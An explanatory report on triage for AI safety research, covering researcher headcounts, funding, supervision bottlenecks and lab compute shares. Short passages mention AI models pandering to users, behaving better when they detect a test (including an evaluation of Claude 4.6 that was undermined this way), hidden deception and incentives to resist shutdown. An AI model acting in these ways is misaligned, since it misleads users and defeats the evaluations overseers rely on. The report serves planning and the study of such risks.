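# Planning AI safety research when researchers, compute and time are fixed

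## What does triage mean in planning AI safety work?

AI safety research is meant to make AI models less likely to cause serious harm, whether people misuse them or the models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes do the rest.

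A frontier lab first trains a model on an enormous amount of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and behave as the lab intends. The lab then tests the model and releases it. Every stage uses compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run models. Capability research, which aims to make models more capable, uses the same chips as safety research and often needs the same kind of people.

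Safety work happens at nearly all of these stages. During training, researchers try to make the model behave well, for instance by giving it inputs designed to make it fail and correcting the failures. This is difficult. For example, a chatbot that learns to say things users approve of can end up pandering to their opinions. Before release, testers measure what the model can do and what it tends to do. One such test, an uplift study, compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to explain its behaviour, hoping to find things, such as deception, that its answers would not reveal.

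Monitoring begins once people are using the model. Filters check answers before they reach the user, and other tools look for accounts whose users seem intent on misuse. Security work protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and keeps the model from acting outside the computer systems assigned to it. Theory deals with more general questions, such as how to build a goal-directed system that has no incentive to stop its operators from switching it off. All six kinds of work, and the examples here, appear in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a list of research topics that came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials.

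An experienced researcher who spends the spring on interpretability can't also spend it on monitoring, and chips running one experiment aren't available for another. Doctors facing this kind of shortage use triage.

### The rule in medicine

"Triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and once referred to sorting produce such as coffee. Slawson (2016), in *The Development of Triage*, traces the word's first known medical use to the French in World War I, but the practice is older. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in the French revolutionary armies and later under Napoleon, began sorting the wounded in about 1792. Turner and Shah (2024), in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*, credit him with founding the modern system. His rule was to begin with the most dangerously wounded, "without regard to rank or distinction". Slawson does not count this as triage in the later sense because Larrey's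 priorities were different.

Larrey sorted patients by how badly they were hurt. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed that surgeons concentrate on patients who needed treatment at once and for whom it was likely to work, while those with lighter wounds and those who would probably die anyway waited. Considering whether treatment would work is the difference that matters for research planning. *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) describes a surgical manual of the World War I era that took the idea further. In the manual's example, a hospital of 300 or 400 beds suddenly receives 1,000 or more cases. Even an urgent and treatable patient might have to wait there if surgeons could treat a dozen others, almost as urgent, in the time that one operation would take.

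Suppose a surgeon has four hours. One patient has a 10% chance of survival without surgery and a 40% chance with it, and the operation takes all four hours. Four other patients each have a 50% chance without surgery and a 90% chance with it, and each operation takes one hour. Operating on the first patient saves 0.3 lives on average, while operating on the other four saves 1.6, so the first patient goes last despite being the most gravely ill.

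An ordinary emergency room can treat the sickest first because it can treat everyone, and the others only wait longer. After a disaster, it may not be able to treat everyone. Even then, most triage decisions are about what level of treatment each patient gets, and doctors seldom refuse a patient outright. According to *Disaster Medicine Triage* (2024), the consensus is to weigh the incremental improvement in survival. A harsher variant is "ex-post" triage, which *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* describes as stopping one patient's intensive care in favour of another patient. A research team does something similar when it drops a half-finished project for a more promising one.

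The rule leaves open what counts as benefit. When the first shipment of penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, US military physicians gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea rather than those with infected wounds. Iserson and Moskop give this as an example of triage meant to return men to duty. If the aim had been to save lives, the order might well have been the reverse. A safety plan also has to define benefit, because a team that wants to reduce the harm chatbots do to vulnerable users this year will rank projects differently from a team that wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe in three years' time.

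Iserson and Moskop also reserve the term "triage" for cases that meet three conditions: resources are scarce, someone assesses each patient, and that person follows an established plan rather than deciding on the spot. They call drawing up the plan beforehand "triage planning", which is closer than triage itself to what a research team does at the start of a planning period.

### What the next researcher adds

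In research, triage means choosing what to do first, later or not at all, based on how much good each unit of a scarce resource would do. The next researcher therefore need not go to the most serious problem. Nobody may know how to make progress on it, plenty of capable people may already be working on it, or it may need something other than research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the July 2026 update of the Singapore document, treats AI-generated sexual abuse imagery as a serious and growing harm but describes the science there as comparatively mature. Better protection depends mostly on the adoption of common standards, along with safeguards that users cannot easily remove from a model. One more researcher looking for new detection methods would probably add less than someone who got companies to use the existing ones.

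Severity still matters, because slightly reducing an enormous harm can be worth more than eliminating a minor one. But it is only one factor in the estimate, and ranking by severity alone leaves out the others.

The value V(R) is the good that the best available plan can do with an amount R of some resource, such as researcher-months. The *marginal value* of one more unit is V(R + 1) − V(R). The first smoke alarm in a house has a high marginal value and the tenth has almost none, even though fire is just as dangerous as before.

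A resource is a *binding constraint* when having more of it would let the plan achieve more. If someone is roasting chickens for twenty guests in one small oven, a second oven would help a great deal and a second cook would not help at all, so the oven is the binding constraint. Several constraints can bind at once, and relieving one can make another binding.

*Lead time* is the time from starting a project to having a result that a lab can use on a real model. A long lead time can rule out a project even if it would do more good than any other once finished, just as a passport that takes six weeks to arrive is no help for a flight in four weeks.

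*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability, applies the marginal question to its own field. It notes that current methods usually scale poorly with model size, and that a strong focus on them may divert resources from more immediate protection such as safety training and behavioural safeguards. It asks investors to estimate the marginal safety improvement, relative to other uses of the same resources, before investing on a large scale. This demand is fair but difficult to meet, as the objections below show.

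The medical comparison also fails in places. Some philosophers think triage by total benefit wrongs the patient who loses out. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) discusses John Taurek's argument that a doctor who can save either one person or five others should give each person an equal chance, perhaps by flipping a coin. Research projects have no claim to an equal chance, though the people exposed to a neglected harm may have one. Projects also depend on each other more than patients do. For example, an interpretability finding may reduce the resources needed for monitoring, so the value of either project can depend on what the team does about the other.

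### A list and a budget

Many published agendas for AI safety are coverage plans, meaning they list all the problems worth working on but set no budget. The 2025 Singapore document is a thorough example. Its contributors, from 11 countries, met on 26 April 2025 and worked from a draft that combined earlier agendas from labs, academics and government bodies. They sorted the field into three areas. Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasting, and secure ways for outside auditors to examine a model. Development ranges from filtering training data to interpretability and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification. Control covers monitoring, off-switches, watermarks for AI-generated content, and methods that might let weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

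The document suggests further work on most of its topics and calls for faster investment in the field as a whole. It does not set a budget or staffing levels, or rank the topics. The head of a twelve-person team could use it to find many worthwhile projects, but not to decide which ones to drop.

This is partly because the contributors wanted common ground among competing companies and governments, which tend to disagree about rankings. The 2026 edition, with contributors from 13 countries, adds the resilience of society as a fourth area and identifies several critical needs, including better protection against misuse and tests that still work when a model recognises them as tests. It also acknowledges that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. A coverage plan is still useful to a triage planner because it may include projects the planner hadn't thought of.

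*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda for the security of AI systems, asked more than 20 experts to name the ten most important priorities and, separately, the ten most cost-effective ones. Asking both questions is useful because the most important priorities may not be the most cost-effective. This goes part of the way towards a triage plan, which would also include how many people, how much compute and how many months are available, which projects fit within those limits, and which projects the team will leave undone. A worked example later in this report shows how to calculate which projects fit.

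A safety team's people, compute and time are largely fixed over a planning period of some months. The team can seldom hire and train a senior researcher (someone who can choose research questions, judge results and supervise others without oversight) in time to help, and it has only the compute the lab has assigned to it. Over several years all of this can change. What is fixed also depends on who is planning. Iserson and Moskop distinguish the decisions of a doctor facing particular patients from those of legislators and administrators who share out health funds. A safety team is mostly in the doctor's position, while the lab's executives are in the administrator's and could in principle move chips from one use to another well within the period in which the team has to treat its compute as fixed.

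### Two objections

Critics of the approach can object that if the limits are somebody's decision, planning around them may help to keep them in place. Iserson and Moskop complain that discussions of triage in their own field usually concern when and how to cut the "pie", not whether to cut it at all. The complaint has more force in AI than in a field hospital, because a lab chooses how to divide its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, the three uses modelled in the October 2026 economics paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. A safety team that manages well on a small share may make that share look sufficient. On this view, the team would achieve more by demanding a larger share or supporting proposals to slow AI development. The critics could add that, according to the 2026 Singapore document, researchers had predicted several prominent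 incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them. Market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent these incidents, and a better order of research projects would not have been either.

A planner can reply that a surgeon who campaigns for more beds still has to decide which patient to treat first tonight. A safety team's plan may even help it argue for more resources, if the plan shows what the team would do with two more people and what will go undone without them. We can't tell from the comparison with medicine whether teams in practice do both or just plan and stop asking for more, because that depends on their institutions.

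The other objection is that ranking projects by benefit requires estimating the benefit, which is difficult. Moskop and Iserson note that consequences are often very hard to predict, especially in unfamiliar, chaotic and fast-changing settings. AI development fits that description rather well. Even in emergency rooms, where staff sort patients using detailed scales, agreement between assessors is good but not excellent. A team comparing a new filter with a theory of how AI systems form goals has much less to go on. The team can measure within weeks how many more attacks the new filter blocks than the old one. The theory may have no comparable measure for years, so it is likely to rank lower on estimated benefit, even if it bears on more dangerous future systems.

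A score also does not guarantee that the result means much. The evaluation group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and concluded that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), because the model so often wrote that it might be in a test. A planner can try to correct for the bias toward work that has a score by adding a rough guess for work that has none, but the people best placed to make that guess are usually the ones who want to do the work.

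## How many people do AI safety research, and can money add more?

About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed public count. About 600 of them did technical research, and the other 500 did work such as policy research, forecasting and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. A 2022 estimate by the same person was 300 in technical research and 100 in everything else.

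Technical research therefore doubled in three years, which is a steady growth rate of about 26% a year (1.26³ ≈ 2). The curve the compiler fitted to the whole period since 2010 rises more slowly, at 21% a year, partly because the calculation uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding. For example, it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This makes the early field look too big and the growth since then too slow.

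The fivefold rise in other safety work is harder to believe. The compiler's own fitted line shows it growing by about 30% a year, which would only slightly more than double it in three years, so the 2022 figure was probably too low.

The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed how many people each one had from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The table has some errors, such as one version listing Apart Research twice, with 10 people and then with 40. More than half of the technical organisations on the list have five people or fewer, and many of these are a single professor's group or a founder with a few colleagues.

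The technical total is probably too low. It covers organisations that present themselves as working on safety, so it leaves out academics who do similar work under another name, and most Chinese groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put the centre's technical staff at about 18, while the table lists 10. Each revision has raised the figures for past years, because the compiler keeps finding groups that earlier versions missed. One reader extrapolated from those revisions and suggested the true figure for 2025 might be 50 to 100% higher. Some of the policy numbers look too high, though. The table lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the governance of advanced AI.

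Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Extrapolating growth of 26% a year would put technical research at about 750 people by September 2026.

### Safety staff at the labs

The 2025 count includes 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together. Six months later, a newspaper column, Olson's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a much larger number. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the column counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

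| Lab | Technical safety researchers, 2025 count | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | dozens of staff moved to safety work and over 100 more moving (November 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 30 to 50 (2024, from its own staff) |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 (March 2026) |
| Meta | 5 | |
| xAI | not listed | two or three (March 2026) |

The gap between 15 and 200 at OpenAI probably comes mostly from different definitions of who counts. Someone who studies whether future models might deceive their operators would be included in either count. An engineer who maintains ChatGPT's filters also does safety work, but the 2025 count was meant to cover teams that work full-time on advancing safety research. Planners should use a number nearer the low end to estimate how many people could take on a new research question, and the higher number to estimate how many could put a finished method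 into a product.

Google DeepMind's safety research staff, put at 30 to 50 people, grew by 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024. The lab's main group on existential risk from AI is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now focuses more on getting its methods into production. Hiring at the lab as a whole has become harder. According to data from the firm Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind hired about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. A quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic.

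OpenAI has reorganised its safety work so often that it is hard to track how many people do it. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. The team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, and its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that month. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Obsolete reported that the AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and that Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November.

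In February 2026 OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In the summer its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and TNW reported that the lab had merged safety into its research organisation. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI denied this. In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson says that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the new structure would bring "deeper integration" between research, safety and model development, according to Calcalist.

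A reorganisation doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people doing safety research. OpenAI's argument for integration is reasonable, since a safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can fix problems earlier. But there may no longer be a senior person whose whole job is to decide which safety questions come first. With 200 people spread across a company, not having that person may matter more than losing a few researchers.

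People who leave a lab often stay in the field. Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes moving from Anthropic to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety, and that the public can do little about this without seeing what the labs are building. A move like Benton's leaves the field's headcount unchanged but removes someone from a team that can work directly on unreleased models.

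Anthropic has recently moved people from capability work to safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff in recent months, mainly from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running finished models). They will work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were in the process of moving at the end of November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, also gives the figure of more than 100. Both reports take this figure from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), so they are not independent evidence for it.

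If they all move, the newcomers will equal more than a quarter of the safety staff Olson counted at four labs. No hiring round could have added that many experienced engineers so quickly. Many of the newcomers will do security and safeguards work, though, where knowing the company's systems is very useful. How much safety research they add depends on who chooses the questions they work on.

### Safety papers by people outside the field

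Many people publish on AI safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Conference papers give some idea of how many. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and put 2,328 of them (4.2%) under AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not yet including NeurIPS 2026, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

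The project then searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available did, or 16%. Most of the growth therefore came from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss. Searching only those parts of the papers will have missed some links, but it would have to have missed a great many to change this conclusion.

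That is the best evidence that the field can grow quickly. A professor who writes a safety paper can already choose questions and supervise students, and a grant can pay for more of both. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, was trying to reach researchers like these when it published *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025. It planned to give about $40 million over five months and was prepared to spend more if it received enough good proposals.

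However, the papers are spread unevenly across problems. Interpretability has 657 and alignment training has 457, but AI control, which means using a model safely even if it is working against its operators, has only 9. "Model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, have 5. Conference counts understate the work on these topics because safety organisations publish much of their research as reports and blog posts. Even so, a lab that needs ten more people on control won't find them through conference proceedings. The boundary between safety and ordinary machine learning is also unclear. For example, 298 of the papers are about adversarial robustness, meaning whether a system still works when given inputs designed to fool it, which researchers also study for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

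### Why senior time is the hardest part to expand

Suppose a team suspects that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. A capable junior researcher could run thirty experiments on this by the end of next week. A senior researcher would look for the one whose result would change what the lab does, and might well decide that none of the thirty would change it.

The team runs an experiment anyway, and after some extra training the model gives 80% fewer deceptive answers. It may have become more honest or only learned to recognize this test. Someone has to know what further check would show which happened, and be willing to discard two months of work if the result is bad. The junior researcher also needs someone to notice when the project is stuck and to explain why an approach that looked promising was a poor choice, so that the next project goes better.

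MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a lack of senior people who could supervise others was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Even with money available, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well.

Paying for more junior researchers might reduce how much a team gets done if it has too few senior researchers to supervise them. Suppose a senior researcher works 40 hours a week, needs 20 of them to choose questions and check results, and spends 5 hours a week on each junior. Each senior researcher can then supervise four juniors, so a team with three senior researchers can supervise twelve. If a donor pays for twelve more juniors, each senior researcher has eight and spends all 40 hours supervising them. The 24 juniors are then running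 experiments without anyone deciding which ones are worth running.

Training more senior researchers takes years. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people across the field for MATS and sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from each one, "connectors" come up with new research directions, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects. The interviewees wanted iterators most. Hiring one from outside AI safety could still require six months or more of extra training. Hiring a connector from outside was close to impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly through long practice alongside others who do it. MATS's research phase lasted only ten weeks, so the programme chose applicants who already had most of the skills they needed.

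Let S be the number of senior researchers and m the number of juniors each one supervises. If a share p of those juniors become senior after T years, and nobody leaves, the field then has

S(1 + pm)

senior researchers. With four juniors each, half of whom succeed after four years, the number triples, which is about 32% a year. These values are invented and rather generous. If 10% of the original senior researchers leave each year, growth falls to about 28%. Money can raise m somewhat, and can raise S by attracting experienced people from other fields, but it can do very little about T. In the first six months almost none of the juniors become senior, however large the budget.

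By late 2025, demand for senior people had grown. The interviewees expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the routine experiments, and said that AI coding tools already helped experienced engineers more than beginners. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that organisations struggled most to find people who could lead work independently. In the *AIS Hiring Snapshot* of eight organisations, 6% of advertised openings were accessible to people early in their careers and 46% had an explicitly senior title. Some of these senior posts, such as chief of staff, are not research roles.

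Research fellowships in AI safety should produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three or four times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count. MATS runs at least three cohorts a year, each with more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors, according to its job advertisement *Program Talent Manager*. That is about two fellows per mentor, and the graduates will still need supervision from whoever hires them.

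Organisations respond by being extremely selective. They rely on recommendations from people they trust, because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't replace. Some said a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many candidates but would produce less finished research.

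BlueDot and MATS both train people for the field, so they have some interest in finding a shortage of talent. But MATS did report evidence against its main conclusion. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but were held back by internal headcount limits that an executive could have lifted.

### Where the money comes from

Charitable funders direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, expected this to exceed $1 billion soon and perhaps to reach several billion. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, including salary, overheads and some computing power, $1 billion would pay for 2,500 researchers, about four times as many people as worked in technical AI safety in 2025. Much of the money will go to policy work and other things, but there could still be more funding than researchers to spend it on.

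Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, probably provides well over half of the charitable money. Among the conference papers, 120 acknowledge its support, while 10 acknowledge support from the Long-Term Future Fund, the next largest charitable funder. Coefficient Giving doesn't fund some types of project at all, and people who propose one may have few other places to apply.

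The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could become a much larger funder. After the company's restructuring in October 2025, it held a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. It promised an initial $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", which includes safety but is much broader. The size of that promise is weak evidence of how many safety researchers the foundation will be paying a year from now.

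Governments spend mostly on staff. The 2025 count lists 50 technical staff and 25 others at Britain's AI Security Institute, and 50 people working on governance at the European AI Office. The British institute also set up a £15 million fund for outside alignment research in July 2025. Government spending is small next to the private fortunes, but it doesn't depend directly on an AI company's share price.

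Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 may change the totals most. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees have pledged shares. The market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, by the Associated Press's figures. If the holders of 1% of the company gave a tenth of their shares to AI safety, the field would receive $1.75 billion, more than it now receives in a year. The money may take a while to arrive, because employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before they can sell. Many donors will also choose other causes.

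### What it buys, and when

Within six months, money can pay for people who already know how to do the work. A professor with a suitable project can take on a postdoctoral researcher who was about to leave for industry. An organisation can hire a software engineer to maintain its tools or a manager to run its projects. It can also pay its senior researchers enough to stay, which does not increase the headcount but may be the best use of the money. Fellowships can also add places if they can find enough mentors.

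A lab can act faster still by reassigning its staff, as Anthropic is doing. This works better for some jobs than for others, and the late-2025 interviews help to explain why. Labs separate research from implementation, the work of getting a safety method into a real product without making the model worse at anything else. They usually fill implementation jobs with their own engineers, who know the company's code, and outsiders can't practise this work elsewhere. An engineer from the pretraining team could be useful on monitoring within weeks, but few people on that team will have much of the experience needed to decide what to monitor for.

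Hiring someone new takes longer. If a foundation approves a grant in January, and the organisation needs three months to find a good candidate and six more to train them, the new hire's first independent work appears in the autumn. From April until then, a senior researcher has to supervise them, and the hire may well slow the team down. A team that has to finish a project by the summer would do better without the extra person.

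New organisations and senior researchers take years to develop. A donor who wants more of them in 2029 should fund junior researchers and their mentors now, even though a plan covering only the next six months will show no benefit from it.

### Talent, grantmakers or managers

Hazell thinks grantmakers are in short supply. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and if they had to give away $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million on average. Much of the job is creating projects, for instance by persuading a suitable person to found an organisation, so good projects go unfunded or never start when there are too few grantmakers. Foundations have been hiring. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled in about a year, and Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten.

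Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, partly agreed with both sides. He agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the foundation's technical safety funding. But when the foundation looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready for funding. If grantmakers were the only limit, it should have found many strong proposals waiting.

Hazell could reply that there is no pile of ready projects because nobody had the time to build it. A founder who has never talked to a funder doesn't write a proposal. This is plausible, so the number of ready projects can't settle whether talent or grantmaking is the limit. It would help to know what happens after a foundation triples its staff. If the new grantmakers mostly find projects led by experienced people who had been doing something less useful, Hazell is right. If they mostly bid against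 one another for the same few leaders, talent is the limit and more grantmakers will just raise salaries. Nobody seems to have published data on this yet.

The two shortages also overlap, because an experienced researcher who becomes a grantmaker stops doing research. Foundations partly avoid this by hiring younger people, but then inexperienced staff have to judge difficult proposals.

A shortage of managers may be the easiest to fix. In the interviews by yams and colleagues, growing organisations wanted amplifiers once they reached about 20 people, and many suitable candidates were available outside the field. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more of them was an easy way to build the field. In the earlier example, a senior researcher spent 5 hours a week on each junior. If 3 of those hours went on schedules, paperwork and career advice, a manager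 could take them over, and the senior researcher's 20 hours of supervision would be enough for ten juniors instead of four.

In practice it won't work that neatly, because a manager has to understand the research to notice that a project is in trouble, and the senior researcher would have ten sets of results to judge. But a team could try this within six months without first finding another senior researcher. Over two or three years, the number of grantmakers will probably matter more, because by then new organisations can make a difference and somebody has to pick their leaders.

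### If AI companies lose value

Most of the new money depends on the price of technology shares. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's donors hold Anthropic shares. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, owe their fortune largely to Facebook, now Meta, which is also spending heavily on AI. A fall in share prices could also affect the labs' own safety teams, since the same companies pay them.

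These prices move a lot. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the IPO, as Thomas Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), and on 30 November they rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan. When a donor promises a number of shares, nobody knows how much money they will provide. If an organisation hires forty people based on such a promise and the shares lose half their value, it may have to let twenty of them go after its senior researchers have spent a year training them.

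If AI companies' share prices fell sharply because progress had stalled, however, safety researchers would have more time, so some of the lost money would matter less. The fall would also make it harder for labs, which pay partly in shares, to outbid universities and non-profits for experienced people. But share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models are, such as higher interest rates or too many data centres. Funders can protect their grantees by selling shares early and setting aside several years of salaries in cash. They would miss any later rise in the price, but that is a reasonable trade for keeping a research team together.

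## How much computing power do labs give to safety research?

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. AI-driven R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering, used about 12%. Both figures are from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

These are shares of R&D compute, so they exclude the chips used to answer customers' questions. If R&D uses half of the company's chips, safety work uses about 3% of the total. The two figures may also overlap, because the compute used by an AI agent running a safety experiment could be counted in both.

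The 6% estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. The figure is so far Anthropic's own, but the company plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations check this and similar metrics.

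A single week's figure gives only a rough idea of safety's share of R&D compute. Suppose a lab's safety researchers use 5,000 chips every week. In a quiet week the rest of R&D uses 45,000, and safety gets 10%. When a large training run starts, the rest of R&D uses 120,000 and safety's share falls to 4%, even though the safety researchers use as many chips as before. The share could also jump in the weeks before a release, when testers need more chips. Anthropic's figure also dates from before it moved staff to safety work in the autumn, and those people will need compute too.

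No other frontier lab seems to have published a comparable share. Even each lab's total compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) infers it from disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and analysts' estimates.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years on the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It made the promise when it announced its Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year.

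*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

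These sources spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. But Jan Leike said publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Either way, the team of about 25 people seems to have depended on Sutskever's influence to get compute, despite a public promise.

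Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, according to one of Kahn's sources. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have refused nearly every request the team made and still have had time to keep its promise by July 2027.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI told a group of US senators that its commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding it. The original announcement partly supports this broader reading, since it said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. However, it also introduced the new team and the 20% together, and said the compute was for aligning superintelligence, so work on the safety of current products doesn't obviously qualify. Without published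 accounts of OpenAI's compute use, outsiders can't check whether it has kept the promise under either interpretation.

The words "secured to date" matter even more, because they limited the promise to the chips OpenAI had in 2023. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. It estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 at the end of 2023, so a fifth would be about 20,600. The table shows that amount as a share of OpenAI's later totals, and does the same for the 5%-a-year reading.

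| End of year | OpenAI's total, in H100-equivalents | 20,600 chips as a share | 5,150 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Someone who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute every year would have expected about 350,000 chips for safety by the end of 2025, 17 times as many as the wording required. The calculation is rough because the promise came five months before the first estimate. "Secured" may also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger.

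Timing also affects how useful the compute is. By 2027, 20,600 H100-equivalents will be such a small part of OpenAI's total that giving them to safety research would barely affect the company's other work. In 2023, the same amount would have let the Superalignment team try its larger experiments while the results could still influence the next few models.

### Shares and amounts

A lab's safety compute is its total compute multiplied by the share that goes to safety. OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a lab could cut its safety share from 6% to 3% in a year and still give its safety researchers twice as much compute as before.

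A research planner mainly needs to know the amount of compute available for safety research, because it determines which experiments the team can run. The share of the lab's compute is more useful to someone who wants to know whether safety research is keeping up with capability research. Some safety experiments also need more compute as models grow. If a test has to run on the lab's newest model, and that model uses four times as much compute per answer as the previous one, a team with twice as many chips can run only half as many tests.

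In dollars, Anthropic's 6% probably comes to several hundred million a year. The calculation needs five assumptions:

1. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. This is Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, and it is almost certainly too low for July because the company has been securing more.
2. Half of them worked on R&D, as at OpenAI in 2025. Six per cent of that half is about 36,000 chips.
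3. A chip costs about $16,000 a year, or $1.80 an hour. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which makes the 2025 budget about $17 billion. Its fleet that year averaged a little over a million H100-equivalents, taking the midpoint between the start and the end of the year.
4. Anthropic pays about the same price as OpenAI.
5. The week in July was typical.

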